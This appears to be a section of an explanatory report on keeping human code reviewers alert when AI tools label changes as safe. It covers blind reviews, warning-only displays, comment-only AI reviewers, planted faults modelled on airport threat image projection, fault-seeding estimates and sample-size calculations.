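Suppose a reviewer stops 50% of harmful changes and 10% of harmless ones when the label is hidden, but 20% and 2% when she can see it. Her sensitivity barely changes, from 1.28 to 1.21, while her criterion rises from 0.64 to 1.45. She can still tell harmful changes from harmless ones about as well, but she needs more evidence before she objects. A large drop in sensitivity would have made it more likely that she had stopped reading the relevant code.

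A reviewer in such a trial who notices that the label is missing may suspect a test and read more carefully than usual, which would exaggerate the label's harm. If months of accurate labels have made her careless, she will be careless in the blind reviews too, and the comparison will understate the harm. The 5% sample measures how a visible label affects a reviewer who is already used to labels, not how she would work if she had never had them.

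### Warnings without an all-clear

Instead of delaying the verdict, a team could show warnings and never display the word "safe". In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, brief warnings reduced the number of bad recommendations that people followed. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, a larger experiment on mental health emergencies, also favours this approach. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police. They called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men when a biased AI told them what to do, but their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without AI when it gave only a descriptive flag.

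According to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, the flag appeared when the AI perceived a risk of violence, and nothing appeared when it judged the risk to be small. Unlike the recommendations, the display described a risk instead of prescribing an action, and it had no all-clear. The wording may account for the whole benefit.

Reviewers can also treat the absence of a warning as a safety label, as Skitka's students and the British film readers did. This should do less harm if warnings are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are harmful, and the software flags only 20 changes, 15 of them harmful. Then 8.7% of the unflagged changes are harmful, close to the overall 10%, so a missing flag gives the reviewer little reason to relax. But the software now flags only 15 of the 100 harmful changes, instead of 80.

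### Evidence without a verdict

The tool could also describe what a change does without showing a rating. For the shop's pull request, it might report that the fourth file changes who may open an order, with a link to the relevant line. This resembles the prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested, which more than halved approvals of forbidden requests.

The description should help the reviewer consider more than one answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises many forcing designs because they withhold the recommendation at first but still explain only the machine's choice. A list of reasons why the pull request is low-risk would have this fault even if it never used the words "low risk". A better display would give the evidence for and against the change being harmless.

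Evidence also has to be quick to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. The link to the permission check would meet that condition, but a page of general reasoning about the four files probably would not. More explanation does not always help, either. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which partial explanations of an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance, apparently because people had to work out the rest themselves.

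Even when the verdict is hidden, any selection of evidence guides the reviewer's search. If the tool describes only three of four files, she may assume the fourth is safe, just as she might if the tool listed no problems.

### Comments without approval

A team can also let a tool comment but not approve. An earlier edition of GitHub's instructions said that Copilot "always" left a "Comment" review, which doesn't count towards required approvals. Since September 2026, leaving only a comment has been GitHub's default for Copilot rather than a fixed rule.

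The default limits Copilot's authority but doesn't limit its influence on human reviewers. Every review still includes the approval assessment that GitHub introduced, so they see a verdict whether or not it counts. A comment-only tool would have to omit that assessment, and its comments would still direct reviewers' attention to whatever they mentioned, as GPT-4's did in Tufano's experiment.

Copilot usually finishes its review in less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub, so its comments will normally be there when a colleague opens the pull request. But a person can also request the review by hand. Where Copilot doesn't run automatically, the shop's reviewer could submit her own review before clicking "Request". Her first review would then be blind, without any new software.

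## Planting known faults to keep reviewers alert

Harmful changes are rare whether or not reviewers can see a safety label, and people often overlook what they rarely find. Many airports deal with this by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. A software team could similarly plant faults in code to keep reviewers alert and to measure how many more faults they miss when a change has a safety label.

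### Why people miss rare things

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives these figures and lists later experiments that found the same effect with road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

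*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and need more evidence before they report a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* says that people can get so used to answering "absent" that they give that answer too quickly. A reviewer who has clicked "approve" all morning could make the same mistake.

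Professionals also do worse when targets are rare. Wolfe and other researchers later gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags, with banned items common only in the fourth set. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners did better on that set and stayed better on the fifth, when banned items were rare again. Practice may also have improved their results on the fifth set, since it came last.

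The rarity of each kind of item also matters. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches by game players looking for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15% (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). So a code reviewer who often finds bugs may still be poor at spotting a rare kind, such as a loosened permission check.

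An accurate safety label makes harmful changes rarer among those marked safe. In the first example, 10% of all changes were harmful, but only 2.5% of those labelled "low risk". If better software mislabelled two harmful changes instead of 20, about one in 400 changes with that label would be harmful. The reviewer might then miss a larger share of them because she had learned that they were rare, even if she never deferred to the label. The same effect should make her more alert when she reviews the flagged changes, 40% of which were harmful.

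Part of this shift is sensible, because a reviewer should demand more evidence of a fault when faults are rare, unless missing one would be very harmful. These experiments also involved scanning pictures, whereas reading code may depend more on whether a person understands the places she looks at than on how many she looks at.

### Fake weapons in real bags

Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that airports do this with about 1–4% of bags. When a screener presses the button to report a threat, a message immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, she examines the image again without it. She also gets a message if she misses a fake.

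Planting fake threats makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback and measures how well they do. The evidence that it improves detection comes mainly from simpler tasks. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes. In one experiment with 81 students, planting extra targets raised the detection of real ones from 68.7% to 74.4%, with hardly any false alarms.

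To help, the planted targets had to resemble the real ones. In another experiment, students who saw only one of the two letters planted became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested a reason. When one letter made up most of the planted targets, students looked first at shapes that resembled it, but they did not inspect more shapes overall. If a software team planted only loosened permission checks, its reviewers might therefore get better at finding those but not, for example, leaked passwords.

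Becker and colleagues also used far more fakes than airports do. In the blocks with fakes, a quarter of the images were planted, which doubled the share containing a target from 20% to 40%. A team that made a quarter of its reviews fake would lose a lot of time. In earlier experiments, bursts of frequent targets with feedback also improved detection, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that these bursts increased false alarms.

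There is little direct evidence from airports, partly because performance data are often secret. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

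There is better evidence that planted images measure performance. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,199,838 planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests. Overall, screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images, so the rate for planted images overstated how well they would detect a real threat.

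Screeners found more of the fake threats over the years. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the stored images, but Buser and colleagues could not separate the two effects. The researchers also warn that screeners who only ever see fake threats may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted image. They recommend continuing the covert tests partly for this reason.

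### Fakes that look fake

Screeners sometimes recognise a planted image because it looks wrong. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images and estimated that 34% were unrealistic. A bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. An estimated 65% of images were unrealistic when the fake was among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it was in a bag.

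The visual flaws seem to affect detection less than the use of simple bags does. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 other screeners on the same images. They estimated that a badly aligned fake was 6.5 percentage points easier to find, but because about one in six was badly aligned, this raised overall detection by only about one point. Leaving out images of simple bags lowered detection by about ten points.

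The equivalent mistake in code review would be to plant a glaring bug in a ten-line change. Reviewers would catch it, and their manager would overestimate how well they would do with a subtle fault spread over four files. An unusual variable name or a line unrelated to the developer's request could also reveal that a fault was planted. Adapting real faults from the team's past incidents to the new code would avoid some of these problems, though long-serving reviewers might remember the faults.

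### Estimating how many faults remain

Programmers have been planting faults for decades. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills and compares it to estimating the size of a fish population by marking some of the fish. The share of planted faults that people find serves as an estimate of the share of real ones they find:

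estimated real faults = real faults found × faults planted / planted faults found

Suppose a team plants 20 faults in a set of changes, and its reviewers find 8 of them along with 10 real faults. The estimated total of real faults is 10 × 20 / 8 = 25, so the reviewers missed an estimated 15.

This estimate assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to find. If the reviewers find 40% of the planted faults but only 20% of the real ones, the ten real faults they found were out of 50, and they missed 40 instead of 15. The 1977 report also notes that some real faults may be so hard that nobody finds them, in which case the estimate covers only the easier ones.

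Chance matters too with numbers this small. Finding eight of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate of about 19% to 64%. The estimate of 25 could therefore be from about 16 to 52, even if planted and real faults are equally hard to find.

Planting known faults can also show how often the labeling software is wrong. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted defects in a copy of an AI-written toolkit and had eight AI models review it. Each model caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached it, so m, the share of harmful changes passed as safe, ranged from 2% to 34%. Each model also rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 changes with no planted defect, although most of these objections were about real weaknesses in the tests or code.

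### Testing a label with planted faults

To measure a label's effect on reviewers, the team can put a "low risk" label on a random half of the planted faults and leave the rest unlabelled. If reviewers catch 50% of the unlabelled faults and 35% of the labelled ones, the label has probably lowered their catch rate by 15 points. The team knows about every planted fault, including those that reviewers approved, whereas with blind first reviews it can compare only the harmful changes that someone stopped.

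The number of faults needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

where p1 and p2 are the two catch rates. The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For 50% and 35%, the formula gives 167, and a slightly stricter version gives about 170.

| Catch rate without the label | Catch rate with the label | Planted faults per group |
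|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | about 390 |
| 50% | 35% | about 170 |
| 50% | 20% | about 40 |

Two groups of 170 planted faults make 340 in total. If the team plants faults in 2% of reviews, a typical rate for airports, it would need 17,000 reviews. A large company could complete that many within weeks, but a small team might need years.

The test can also change the behaviour it measures. Suppose 10,000 changes are labelled "low risk" and ten of them are harmful. Planting 170 faults with the same label brings the total to 180, so reviewers who learn about each one will see the label fail about 18 times as often as it normally does. They may then check labelled changes more carefully, as students did in the spacecraft simulation after seeing the aid miss a fault. The test would then understate the harm the label normally does.

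A team that wants an accurate measurement should reveal the planted faults only when the test ends, but a team that mainly wants alert reviewers should reveal each fault immediately. Becker and colleagues found that planting targets helped even without feedback. They still recommend giving feedback, especially after a miss, because a target can't make targets seem more common if nobody notices it.

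### Keeping planted faults out of the product

A planted fault must never reach customers. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* repeats a warning from a standard software engineering guide about leaving inserted faults in the software. The astrophysics researchers avoided this risk by working on a copy. Anthropic's test with paid testers was even safer because it changed only the command on the screen.

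For the online shop, the review tool could show an altered copy of a pull request and keep the original elsewhere. Clicking "merge" would not merge the copy. Whether the reviewer approved or objected, the tool would reveal the planted fault and then ask her to review the original, as an airport screener re-examines the bag. Her first approval can't count, because she approved different code. The message should also make clear that removing the planted fault does not make the rest of the change safe.

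Someone outside the team should keep a list of all the planted faults, and the tool should hide the altered copies from other agents and developers, who might otherwise build on them. The team should not plant faults in urgent repairs, where even a short delay could do harm.

Reviewers will probably accept planted faults more readily if they know about the practice in advance, as the airport screeners did. They may resent it if managers use the results against them. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who score too low. But Buser and colleagues found that telling better screeners from worse ones with even modest reliability took about 100 planted images per screener. They recommend a higher standard when a score has consequences, which took about 160 to 320. A code reviewer who sees one planted fault a fortnight would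 need nearly four years to reach 100. Until then, a team should use the results to judge its labels and procedures, not individual reviewers.

### Rotating reviewers and auditing approvals

Rotating reviewers is cheaper, but the evidence that it helps is weak. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time before they must take a break or do another job. In the laboratory, Buser and her colleagues found that screeners could maintain their performance for an hour, and that ten-minute breaks made no difference. In a four-month field study, detection fell with time only when screeners had to inspect many images per minute.

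This suggests limiting how fast people review before limiting how long they review. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, but that may be partly because the testers who got that far were the ones who clicked fastest. Faults are also just as rare for a fresh reviewer as for the person she replaces, and she may know less about the code.

The other measure that takes little work is to audit long runs of approvals by having a second person reread some of the changes. A long run is not suspicious in itself, since even a perfect reviewer approves nearly everything when harmful changes are rare. According to Becker and colleagues, experiments have had mixed results on whether a second searcher helps with rare targets, and larger audits take more of the second reader's time.

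Audits of ordinary approvals will also rarely find a harmful change. If one change in 1,000 is harmful and the first reviewer catches half of those, about one in 2,000 of her approvals is harmful. An auditor who rereads 50 of her approvals and misses nothing has a 2.5% chance of finding a harmful one. Planting a few faults during a long run would test the reviewer's attention much sooner, though a reviewer who catches half of all faults will still miss three planted ones in a row one time in eight.
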